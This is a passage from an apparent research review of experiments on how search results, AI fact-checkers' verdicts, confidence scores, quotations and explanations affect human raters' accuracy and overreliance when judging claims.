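To test whether search advice helps, Elsweiler and colleagues gave 200 people new misleading articles and a search page with either no tip or one of four, such as wording the search in one's own words. The tips did not significantly improve the quality of the sources people found. The group told to read all the results before writing a search recognised the article as misleading 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the group without a tip. With about 40 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance, and the other three groups did slightly worse than the group without a tip. Everyone searched, so the experiment did not retest whether searching does more harm than not searching.

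### How far the search result can be trusted

The finding appeared in all five experiments, but each kind of design has a weakness. In studies 2 to 4, everyone searched before rating the article a second time. No group rated it again without searching, so part of the change might have come from thinking about the article twice. Studies 1 and 5 avoided this problem by assigning people at random to search or not, but many participants dropped out. In study 5, 62% of the searching group left, compared with 20% of the others. Aslett and colleagues blame an awkward plug-in, and the people who remained in the two groups had similar backgrounds, but they could still have differed in patience or interest in the news. The effect in studies 1 and 5 was also not statistically significant when people rated truth on a seven-point scale.

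The instructions may also have contributed, because they told people who found no trusted source to look for evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". However, a further experiment with some of the instructions removed gave similar results, and people in the comparison groups who searched without being told to were also more likely to believe false articles.

A more serious doubt is whether the articles were labeled correctly, since the fact-checkers' agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis using only articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind. Searching still increased belief, but the effect was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they checked this way. The effect was weakest for the articles that fact-checkers most agreed were false.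 Searching therefore seems to mislead people more about disputable stories than about plain fabrications.

One smaller experiment found the opposite effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched videos containing false claims, rated their credibility, searched online and rated them again. The average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The subject alone can't explain the different results, since study 4 was also about Covid-19. But these viewers gave the videos low ratings from the start, and people who already doubt a claim may look for reasons to reject it. The experiment also lacked a group that rated the videos twice without searching.

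The results complicate the comparison between aids because the "unaided" raters in the Google study by Jain and colleagues could search the web, and searching may have caused some of their mistakes. An automatic fact-checker can also fall into a data void. If it searches for a claim word for word, as the people who pasted in headlines did, it can give the rater passages that appear to confirm the claim.

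### What a designer can check

The designer of a fact-checking tool can measure retrieval recall before any rater uses it. For a sample of claims, a person marks the sentences that settle each one, and the designer counts how often the search returns all of them. Counting claims for which the search returns at least one such sentence overstates recall, as the gap between 81.5% and 93.0% shows. With 200 claims and recall of around 80%, the estimate has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The designer should also check how much of the evidence raters see without clicking, because a sentence in the ninth closed paragraph may not help them much.

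Source quality is harder to measure. According to Elsweiler and colleagues, only 30% of the pages in study 5's search results had a NewsGuard score. The scores also apply to whole sites, and Aslett and colleagues found many true articles on sites they classed as low-quality, so a tool that removed those sites would also remove some good evidence. Keeping the poor results and adding a warning is risky too. In three experiments with imitation Google pages, *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* found that false results did not make people trust the accurate ones less, but that warning banners might backfire. Rewording a claim before searching for it is easy, and the "engineered famine" searches suggest that it can make a big difference for some claims.

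Raters also need a way to report that the evidence doesn't settle the claim. The participant who found nothing about eleven tours had to pick "true" or "false". People use a third option when they have it. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 readers checked claims in news articles built around data, and 15 of their 133 verdicts were "unverifiable". In Elsweiler and colleagues' experiment, 9.5% of participants could not decide whether their article was misleading.

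The "not enough evidence" option works only if raters choose it for the right claims. The labelled sample makes this easy to test, since raters should choose it often when the search has missed a needed sentence and rarely when it has found every one. If the designer scores every such answer as wrong, raters will learn to guess instead. The option gives little protection against misleading evidence, because a person who has found three websites repeating a false story doesn't feel short of evidence. In study 2, some participants answered "could not determine" at first, but after searching, more of them moved to "true" than to "false or misleading".

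## Ten versions of one assistant: showing or hiding its verdict and confidence

In the 2023 experiment by Si and colleagues, participants saw the verdict and the reasons for it together, so the experiment could not show which part of an explanation misleads people. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker whose output comes in separate parts, and showed different parts to different groups of raters. Raters became more accurate overall only when they saw the search results and the quotations the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict.

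In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project given before it had results, Bridgers (2024) said the team wanted to compare displays because information from an AI can help raters but can also lead them to the AI's conclusion.

### How the assistant checks a sentence

Jain and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on examples written by skilled fact-checkers. It learned to follow the same five steps as they did:

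1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim. Each query returns about five results, with a short extract from each page.
3. Select the most relevant quotations from these extracts and list them with their web addresses.
4. Explain whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations, and rate it.
5. Rate the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim in it is.

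In one of the paper's examples, an answer about why some lakes are green includes the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The elements are phosphorus and nitrogen, so the assistant might split the sentence into one claim about each. If it found good evidence for phosphorus but none for nitrogen, it could not rate the sentence as accurate.

A separate program checks that every explanation cites a quotation and that every quotation matches the extract word for word. As with GopherCite, this prevents invented quotations but not misleading ones.

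A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence. After they discarded outputs that failed the format check, about 33 remained on average. The most common rating became the AI's verdict, and the share of outputs that gave that rating became the confidence score. If 20 of 33 outputs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "Accurate" with a confidence of 61%. The assistant only ever rated these sentences accurate or inaccurate, so its confidence could not fall below 50%.

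In most displays, raters saw material from only one of these outputs. To choose it, the researchers trained a reward model on the skilled fact-checkers' preferences between pairs of outputs. They then took the highest-scoring output that agreed with the majority. If the majority in the example above was wrong, a rater would see the highest-scoring of the 20 wrong outputs and none of the 13 right ones. Selecting outputs this way may have made the AI's errors more convincing than a random choice would have.

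The sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The assistant belonged to the same family as the model it was checking, so the two may have shared some mistakes. Three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority judgment as the correct answer.

### What each group saw

One group of raters worked without the assistant, and nine others each had a different display. Each group had about 72 raters. Everyone could search the web, which the 2023 experiment had discouraged, so the quotations had to improve on what raters could find themselves.

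Eight of the displays combined some or all of these parts:

- the search results, with the assistant's queries, the links and the extracts
- the selected quotations, which always came with the search results
- the reasoning about each claim
- the verdict
- the confidence score, shown as a word and a number, such as "low (65%)"

The ninth version, a debate display, showed one full output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. It left out the confidence score.

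Before raters started, the researchers told them that the assistant was still learning, that it could make mistakes and that they should use its information only as far as they thought it valid. Its output appeared in a blue box titled "Experimental AI-generated Fact-check", with a reminder that it might be misleading. Raters also read that the quotations really came from the linked pages but might still be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant". Those who saw a verdict read that it was a prediction and could be incorrect. All the assisted groups saw such warnings, so the experiment can't show how much the warnings helped.

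The researchers gave raters only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, and focused their analysis on the 280 where it was 62% or lower. In an earlier experiment, unaided raters had been more accurate than the AI on these 280. The AI's verdict was right on about 169 of them (60.5%) and wrong on the other 111.

This made it harder for the assistant to help than in the 2023 experiment, where GPT-3.5 was more accurate than the people it advised. Jain and colleagues thought the assistant might make raters less accurate. They also thought its evidence might still be useful, or that raters might notice how often the assistant was wrong and ignore it.

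### The results for each display

The paper gives two figures for the unaided group's accuracy: 69.3% in one chart's caption and 67.3% repeatedly in the appendix. The lower figure is almost certainly correct, because the group's separate scores on sentences the AI judged correctly and incorrectly average about 67.4%. Raters who saw the quotations scored 73.3%, so they gained about six points over the unaided group, rather than the four points implied by the caption.

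The next table covers the unaided group and seven of the nine displays. "Higher" and "lower" are relative to unaided raters.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | No significant gain |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
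| Verdict | Higher | Lower | No significant gain |
| Verdict and confidence score | Higher | Lower | No significant gain |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| All of these and a confidence score | 84% | Lower | No significant gain |
| Debate | No significant change | No significant change | No significant gain |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. For the group with quotations, the same calculation comes within a fraction of a point of the 64.0% in the table, so the 45% is unlikely to be far off.

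When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were about 16 points less accurate than unaided raters, even though the quotations and search results were on the same screen. The 86% and 45% here are close to the 87% and 43% of the 2023 group that had passages and an explanation, but this time the overreliance was statistically significant.

Hiding the reasoning and verdict lowered raters' accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 19 when the AI was wrong. By the accuracy formula, the two displays would give the same average if the AI were right about 74% of the time, close to the break-even point of about 70% in the 2023 experiment. The AI's accuracy on these 280 sentences was well below 74%, so it's not surprising that the quotations had the higher average. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays did better than quotations on sentences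 where the AI was more confident, as the formula would predict.

### A verdict without reasons

People can follow a wrong AI without reading any persuasive argument. One group saw only the word "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", without reasons or evidence. These raters did significantly better than unaided raters when the AI was right. Converting the paper's regression results into percentages suggests that they were right at least 78% of the time, about as often as raters who had the quotations. But Jain and colleagues describe the quotation display as the only one that helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong, so the bare verdict must have misled raters when the AI was wrong.

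The two displays that combined the verdict with reasoning produced the highest accuracy when the AI was right and the most overreliance when it was wrong. Anyone who wants raters to judge a claim for themselves therefore has to remove both the verdict and the reasoning.

### A confidence score that was always low

The confidence score was between 50% and 62% on all 280 sentences. The paper's example labels 65% as "low", so raters who saw a score should have seen "low" every time. The researchers also told them they could read the percentage as the likelihood that the assistant's rating was correct. The scores were fairly accurate in this sense, and a rater who took them seriously would have treated many of the verdicts as little more likely to be right than wrong.

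Most raters did not. When the AI was right, adding the score to the full output lowered raters' accuracy from 86% to 84%, a small change that could be chance. Overreliance remained among the highest of any display. Raters who saw only a verdict and a score were also misled when the verdict was wrong.

Raters may not have known what to do with a low score. It is a reason to doubt the verdict but not to prefer the other answer, so someone who can't settle the claim may still choose the answer with a 58% chance of being right. That would be sensible for a rater with no other information. But unaided raters were right more often than the AI on these sentences, so raters who relied on the score and verdict gave up their own better judgement.

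### Search results without a selection

Raters who saw only the search results spent longer on each sentence than any other group, but were no more accurate than unaided raters, whether the AI was right or wrong. They could already search the web themselves, so these results may have given them more to read but little extra help.

The quotation display showed the same search results plus a numbered list of the sentences the AI selected as most relevant. With this list, accuracy on sentences where the AI's verdict was correct rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. The AI therefore seems to have helped most by picking out the relevant evidence.

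One statistical result for the search-only group is misprinted. For sentences the AI judged correctly, the regression coefficient implies a gain of nearly five points, but the p value beside it implies almost no change. Neither change would be statistically significant. But if the coefficient is correct, the quotations added only about three points to the gain from search results alone.

### Debate between two outputs

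For the debate display, the researchers took the highest-scoring output for each verdict. The two texts always ended in different verdicts, because the AI had reached each verdict on its own in different runs. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 was told which verdict to support, and some of its pairs did not end in different verdicts.

A single output with reasoning and a verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. When raters also saw the opposing output, they did about as well as unaided raters in both cases. On sentences the AI judged correctly, their accuracy was about 69% (converted from the regression result), compared with 71.3% for unaided raters, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

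Raters may have weighed both outputs and found them equally convincing. Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored them, because the display contained twice as much text as the next longest one. They also note that they had not trained the assistant to argue for a given side. The choice of sentences may also have mattered. On these 280, at least 38% of the assistant's outputs disagreed with its own majority, so there were probably reasonable arguments for both sides.

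But a second answer does not always cancel the benefit of the first. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people a model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and accuracy rose mainly where the model's suggestions were right.

### Good quotations behind a wrong verdict

The assistant may find the right page and quote the right sentence, then draw the wrong conclusion in its fourth step. For example, it might rate the sentence about algae inaccurate because the quotation calls phosphorus a "nutrient" rather than a "fertilizer". A rater who saw only the quotation could easily see that it supported the sentence, but one who also saw the verdict might accept a distinction that didn't matter.

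However, hiding the verdict would not protect the rater from mistakes made at earlier steps, because the assistant had already used its judgement in choosing what to show. If it missed the best source, or quoted the one page that disagreed with the others, the quotations themselves would mislead the rater.

Jain and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake as errors, so their result for quotations on these sentences, 64.0% compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, may combine two opposite effects. Sound quotations may have helped raters on some sentences, and misleading ones may have hurt them on others. The researchers acknowledge that checking each step of the output would measure overreliance better. A designer could also use those checks to decide whether to work on the assistant's reasoning or its search.

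Measuring underreliance has a similar problem. Bridgers described rater accuracy below 100% on sentences the AI judged correctly as a sign of too little trust, and Jain and colleagues interpret their results the same way. This makes sense for a group that saw the AI's verdict, where 86% accuracy means raters rejected about one correct verdict in seven. But raters who saw only quotations had no verdict to reject. When they got one of these sentences wrong, they may have misread good evidence or found that the quotations didn't settle the question.

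### More time and more money

Every display made raters slower than the unaided group. Raters who saw quotations took much longer than unaided raters, possibly because they opened the linked pages. Those who saw a confidence score also tended to take longer. Explanations had saved time in the 2023 experiment, but raters who can search the web may treat an AI's output as one more thing to check.

In a repeat of the quotation display, 264 participants completed 14.8 ratings an hour, compared with 25.2 in the first unaided experiment. That experiment also included easier sentences, so the quotations probably account for only part of the difference. Participants in the repeat were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, slightly more than the original group. However, some of them had taken part in earlier experiments, and the researchers did not run a new unaided group alongside them.

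The researchers also tested whether raters would be more careful if they were paid more for accuracy. They repeated three of the conditions with new raters and offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who rated at least six sentences and got 80% of them right.

| What raters saw | Accuracy with ordinary pay | Accuracy with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |
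| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 67.1% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The bonus did raise unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%, though this was barely significant (p = 0.049). Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did not improve in the same way. Judging by the regression result, their accuracy on those sentences was roughly 40%, much lower than that of unaided raters offered the same bonus. Jain and colleagues had expected the bonus to reduce overreliance because earlier research had found that higher rewards did so. The target may have been too high to motivate people whose average accuracy was around 70%.

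The bonus also weakened the case for quotations. When both groups could earn it, raters with quotations scored only 3.5 points higher than unaided raters, a difference that was not significant. Unaided raters who try harder may find much of the same evidence themselves.

### How much the comparison can establish

With groups of this size, two displays had to differ by five or six points on the 280 sentences for the difference to be significant, judging from the standard errors the paper gives for similar comparisons. The six-point gain from quotations only just meets this threshold, and the 3.5-point gap between quotations alone and quotations with reasoning and a verdict is too small. The experiment therefore supports the claim that quotations were better than no assistant, but it doesn't establish that they were better on average than the fuller display.

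The researchers also compared nine displays with the same unaided group, which increased the chance that at least one display would look better by luck. When the AI was right, the gain from quotations had a p value of 0.009, which a strict correction for nine comparisons would raise to about 0.08. If the unaided group happened to contain slightly weaker raters, every display would look better than it was. In a later test with more practised raters, quotations brought no significant benefit.

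The finding that quotations did no harm when the AI was wrong also has a wide margin of error. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 10. Even with a 6-point loss, quotations would mislead raters much less than the reasoning and verdict did. The difference between those two displays, about 19 points when the AI was wrong, is the firmest result in the comparison of displays and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

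## Evidence placed beside a verdict that is always visible

In the Google experiment, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict made many more mistakes when the AI was wrong, even though they had the evidence on the same screen. *Show me the evidence*, published in January 2026 by Greta Warren and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen, seems to contradict this. In that study, people who read an explanation were not significantly more likely to follow a wrong verdict than people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

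### What participants saw and what they had to decide

The 208 participants each assessed eight claims that professional fact-checkers at sites such as Snopes and Full Fact had investigated. For each claim, Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized language model, gave a verdict based on two short extracts from web pages. Every participant saw the verdict and a certainty percentage, and could open each extract with one click. The researchers left out the names of the sources and asked participants to assume that the extracts were reasonably reliable.

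The three groups differed in the text that came with the verdict:

- 69 people read a *verdict explanation*, which quoted the extracts to justify the verdict.
- 70 people read an *uncertainty explanation*, which pointed out where the claim and the extracts agreed or conflicted, and how this raised or lowered the AI's certainty.
- 69 people read no explanation, only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

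Participants imagined that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and for each claim they chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". The researchers had first planned to ask whether the claim was true or false, but changed the question after watching three people try the task while thinking aloud. With the evidence at hand and no time limit, these people often read the extracts and ignored the AI. The new question and a limit of five minutes per claim drew more attention to the AI's output.

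### Use of right and wrong verdicts

| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% | 36% |
| Used the verdict when certainty was high | 66% | 58% | 64% | 63% |
| Used the verdict when certainty was low | 50% | 46% | 44% | 47% |
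| Opened both extracts for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% | 64% |

Participants used the AI's right verdicts about twice as often as its wrong ones, a gap far too large to be chance. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often they used the AI's verdict (p = 0.16) or the size of that gap. Each group made good decisions 68% to 70% of the time, where a good decision means using a right verdict or not using a wrong one.

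The AI's mistakes were easier to catch here than in the 2023 experiment by Si and colleagues, where people had to search ten paragraphs for evidence that was sometimes missing. For all four wrong verdicts, at least one extract contained a sentence that suggested the opposite. The AI judged it true that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, but one extract included the words "Yes, but not all tea bags." It also rejected the claim that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, although one extract contained that same conclusion.

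Some explanations also revealed the AI's mistake. One claim was that the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain who did not wear a rainbow armband at Euro 2020. The AI called this true, but its verdict explanation quoted an extract saying that he was "among many other captains who wore normal armbands". One participant wrote: "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

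The flaw in the verdict explanation for the tea bags was harder to notice. The explanation quoted that most brands use plastic but left out the preceding words, "not all tea bags", so a reader who didn't open the extract could easily have missed the problem. The paper gives no results for single claims, so it doesn't show whether this explanation misled more people than the one about Ronaldo. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations built around the evidence make flaws easier to notice, but they also warn that selective quotation could be highly persuasive, especially when the documents are longer.

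### How people used the extracts

Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both extracts for every claim, and only three opened none. By contrast, few readers follow links to outside pages. The group without explanations was much more likely to open every extract, so explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. The reduced reading didn't measurably increase the use of wrong verdicts, perhaps because one extract was often enough to judge the claim.

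Opening an extract doesn't prove that someone read it. Participants also reported what they had based each decision on. They named the evidence for 68% of decisions, the explanation for 52% and their own knowledge for 20%. These reports are rough, because participants in the group without explanations named "the AI explanation" for 34% of their decisions, although the text they saw only repeated the verdict and the score.

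People who trusted the AI more tended to use its verdicts more and the evidence less. The overall correlation between trust and use of the verdicts was 0.43, but the paper also reports negative correlations between the two within every group. Both results can hardly be right, because average trust was almost the same in all three groups, so one set of figures probably contains a mistake.

Many participants complained that they couldn't tell where the evidence came from, and some tried to work it out from the format, the language and especially the use of statistics. One wrote that they would usually side with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources". Nothing on the screen rated the sources as respectable, so this participant must have inferred it from the numbers.

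The tea-bag claim shows how this habit could mislead people. One extract said that a standard tea bag releases 11.6 billion microplastics into each cup, which sounds like a finding from a scientific report. But the extract came from a company that sells plastic-free tea bags, as its opening sentence made fairly plain. A reader who judged the extract by its figures would have had a reason to accept the AI's wrong verdict.

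### A certainty score that could not help

The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was wrong on half of the high-certainty claims and half of the low-certainty ones. In the high-certainty group, its two wrong verdicts had scores of 73% and 78%, and its two right ones had 67% and 76%. The score therefore didn't help identify which verdicts to trust. Participants couldn't know this, and they used high-certainty verdicts 16 points more often than low-certainty ones.

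The score may also have confused people. The researchers calculated it from how evenly the model spread its probability over "true", "false" and "not enough information", so a low score did not mean the opposite verdict was more likely. But someone who reads "True, 29%" might well conclude the claim is probably false.

In the Google experiment, raters largely ignored a confidence score that was always low. The results may differ because the two groups had different choices. A low score is a reason to check further, which the Copenhagen participants could choose to do, while the Google raters were mostly choosing between "accurate" and "inaccurate". The Copenhagen participants also saw both high and low scores across the eight claims, so a low score stood out.

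### How far the result contradicts the earlier experiments

Everyone in the Copenhagen experiment saw the AI's verdict, including the group without explanations, so the experiment measured what an explanation adds to a visible verdict. It didn't test how people would do with the extracts alone. In the Google experiment, hiding the verdict altogether protected raters.

The 36% is also not directly comparable with the overreliance rates in true-or-false experiments. Someone who believed a wrong verdict but wanted a second source would have chosen "Do more research", which the researchers counted as not relying on the AI. The researchers then asked whether people thought that the AI was wrong or that they needed more information, but don't report how often people gave each answer. Participants also lost nothing by asking for more research, and someone who did so every time would have had an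 overreliance rate of zero.

Extra research takes time. If the AI were right on 90% of 1,000 claims and people behaved as they did in this experiment, they would ask for more research on about 300 claims, of which only 64 would be AI errors, and would publish 36 wrong verdicts. But people might behave differently with a more accurate AI. The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, often with the contradicting sentence one click away, which may have made participants more suspicious.

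Finally, explanations may have had an effect too small for this experiment to detect. The researchers recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. People with verdict explanations used wrong verdicts 4 percentage points more often than people without explanations. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be from 4 points less to 12 points more. In the 2023 experiment, adding an explanation when people already had the passages lowered their accuracy by 11 points when the AI was wrong, which is within that range.

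People who read the uncertainty explanations used wrong verdicts 7 percentage points less often than people who read verdict explanations, a difference that would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But they also used right verdicts 5 percentage points less often, so the uncertainty explanations may only have made people more cautious about using any verdict.

The experiment is good evidence that people can reject many wrong verdicts when short, relevant extracts contradict them, but weak evidence that explanations are harmless. It does not show what happens when the evidence is long, incomplete or hard to interpret.

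### ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines

An older and much larger experiment tested AI verdicts without separate evidence. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 people in the United States 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, some could click to reveal the ChatGPT fact-check, and some saw fact-checks written by people.

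ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain answers for the other two. It did far worse on the true headlines, labeling three as true and four as false and giving uncertain answers for 13. The uncertain answers often said that the event was possible but that ChatGPT had no information on whether it had happened.

The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. When everyone had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, discernment fell by 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error ran from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 1, so a useful benefit is unlikely. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines. Participants knew that ChatGPT had written its fact-checks, but the human ones had no label saying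 who wrote them. Some of the difference may reflect attitudes to AI, though ChatGPT's failure to confirm most true headlines is the more obvious cause.

When DeVerna and colleagues sorted the headlines by ChatGPT's verdict, they found harm in two cases. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT had labeled them false. Belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when its verdict was uncertain, perhaps because people took "it is possible" as mild support. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the first figure rests on only four headlines and the second on two, so other headlines might give quite different results.

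People who could choose whether to see the fact-checks opened about half of them. Those who opened them were 29 percentage points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. But people may have clicked mostly on headlines they already found plausible, so this doesn't show that the fact-checks increased belief. The same problem would affect any comparison between people who opened the Copenhagen extracts and people who didn't.

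ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and its results on the true headlines are weak evidence of how current systems perform, since many of them search the web before they answer. How readers respond to an unsure verdict may matter more today. Even when the verdict accurately reflects the model's uncertainty, it can raise belief in a false claim if readers take it as partial confirmation.

### Explanations that readers found useful

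In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on 406 people, including crowdworkers and journalists. Participants judged news articles on a dashboard that always displayed an AI's truthfulness rating. One group of 133 saw only the article, details such as its source and date, and the rating. A second group of 140 also saw highlighted passages and a readability score. A third group of 133 saw the rating with a written explanation. People wrote these explanations, drawing on Snopes, to imitate an ideal AI's output.

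Participants rated both kinds of explanation as significantly more useful and easier to understand than the dashboard without them. Written explanations scored slightly higher than highlights for usefulness (6.3 versus 6.1), but the difference was not significant. In the group without explanations, 20.3% asked for more information about how the AI had reached its rating, compared with 10.0% of those with highlights and 8.3% of those with written explanations.

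The evidence on accuracy is much thinner. Schmitt and colleagues present it only as a chart, without exact figures or statistical tests. They report that both journalists and crowdworkers had higher median accuracy with written explanations, but individual results varied more. They conclude in one place that explanations helped people detect false information, and in another that explanations do not necessarily improve performance and can lead to overreliance. They give no error rate for the AI, so the study can't show how often people followed it when it was wrong. The written explanations were also based on professional fact-checks, which presumably made them more reliable than a model's own reasons.

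The ratings show that people can like an explanation even if it doesn't help them. In the Copenhagen experiment, people also rated verdict explanations as more useful than the bare restatement of the verdict, but their decisions were no better. Both studies also found that people strongly wanted information about sources. When Schmitt and colleagues asked how people usually judge whether an article is reliable, about 69% of the answers mentioned the source's reputation or credibility.

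### Flawed reasoning and a sentence of confidence

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, varied the quality and tone of explanations independently. Their 68 participants each entered six factual questions into a simulated chatbot and decided whether to accept its answers. Each answer came with step-by-step reasoning, which was sound for three questions and contained a deliberate error for the other three. A sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing doubt, or no added sentence followed the reasoning, and each participant saw all six combinations once.

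| What the reasoning was like | Answers that participants accepted |
|---|---|
| Sound | 94% |
| Flawed | 86% |
| Ended with a sentence of confidence | 96% |
| Ended with neither | 91% |
| Ended with a sentence of doubt | 84% |

The answers that people accepted 86% of the time were probably correct, so this figure is probably not a rate of overreliance. In the example that the paper prints, the chatbot is asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast and correctly answers no in every version. The flawed reasoning first places Miami in California, then notes that it lies on the Atlantic, and ends with the right answer, so accepting that answer was not a mistake. If the other questions worked the same way, the drop from 94% to 86% means that flawed reasoning led people to reject a few more correct answers, which is underreliance.

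The effect of tone is easier to interpret. A sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning" raised acceptance by 12 points compared with a sentence of doubt. The uninformative certainty score in the Copenhagen experiment had a similar effect, of 16 points. In both cases, people adjusted how much they relied on the AI based on a signal unrelated to its accuracy.

The timing of the reasoning made no significant difference. Some participants saw it at once, some after a short delay and some only when they clicked a button, and all three groups accepted between 88% and 95% of the answers. Sun and colleagues write that flawed reasoning lowered trust more than showing no reasoning. Their design can't support that claim, because every answer came with reasoning that participants either saw or could open.

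## Checking AI answers against a source document

Researchers and lawyers use AI to pull details from long documents into tables. Someone who checks such a table knows which document each answer came from. This makes the job easier than judging a news headline, because all the evidence is in that document and any answer it doesn't support is wrong.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three aids for this kind of checking. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific. Each participant judged 15 answers, five from each of three articles about endangered animals. The articles came from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. The answers gave the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended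 actions.

GPT-OSS:20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, wrote the answers. All 15 were right, so the researchers told the same model to write a "plausible but incorrect" alternative to each. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, it changed the location from Scotland to Alberta, Canada. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

Each group of 54 people had one aid:

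- the full article as a PDF, which they could search
- the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, without the rest of the article
- an explanation of the answer by GPT-OSS, without the article

The researchers replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open their aid, so the results describe people who at least looked at it.

### Choosing paragraphs by matching words

The three paragraphs were chosen using BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s. It scores each paragraph by the words it shares with the search query. Rare words count for more than common ones, and a match counts for less in a long paragraph. Each repeat of a word adds less than the one before. With a common setting, a word that appears twice in a paragraph of average length counts about 1.4 times as much as a word that appears once. BM25 matches words, not meanings, so the word "drones" adds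 nothing to a paragraph's score when the query is "unmanned aerial vehicles".

Irons and colleagues built each query from the column name and the answer being checked, so a wrong answer changed which paragraphs people saw. For example, if the answer is Alberta, Canada, but the article mentions neither place, those words can't help BM25 find relevant paragraphs, and the top paragraphs may not name the real location either. Readers could still correctly reject the answer because they would see no support for it.

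The same reasoning can lead people to reject a correct answer. One correct answer listed predators, changes in spring weather, and the loss of eggs and chicks as threats to the capercaillie. If the three paragraphs mentioned only the predators, a cautious reader might reject the whole list.

### Similar accuracy, half the errors caught

The first three columns of figures in this table come from the paper. The last two are calculated from them.

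| Aid | Seconds per judgement | Accuracy | AI answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated) | Right answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 84% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 98% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Judged by accuracy and speed alone, the explanation seems worth using, since people's accuracy was only about five points lower and they finished in little more than half the time.

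The acceptance rates make it possible to work out how many errors people caught. Take 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. Accuracy counts the right answers that people accepted plus the wrong ones they caught. Acceptance counts the same right answers plus the wrong ones they missed. Subtracting acceptance from accuracy removes the right answers and leaves the number caught minus the number missed. For the full article, that is 85.7 − 71.5 = 14.2. The caught and missed answers add up to 30, so people caught 22.1 of the 30, or 74%. As a formula:

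**error detection = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6**

People with the explanation caught 41% of the wrong answers, about half as many as people with the passages. But they accepted more of the right answers, nearly all of them, so the two groups' averages differed only slightly.

The paper plots error detection in a chart, and its statistical tests are consistent with the calculated detection rates. Error detection was 1.18 standard deviations lower with the explanation than with the full article, and 1.78 lower than with the passages. In the second comparison, the paper misprints the name of the passages group as "LLM". Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. The calculated gaps are 33 and 40 points, which would imply standard deviations of 28 and 23 points, similar to the spread that Si and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5's errors. If the share of wrong answers had been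 28% or 32%, none of the three calculated detection rates would change by more than about two points. The 7-point advantage of the passages over the full article could easily be due to chance.

Participants did not seem to notice that they were missing errors. All three groups rated their confidence at just over 4 out of 5. People with explanations rated their trust in the AI that had written the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passages group. They also rated their aid as more useful than the article group did.

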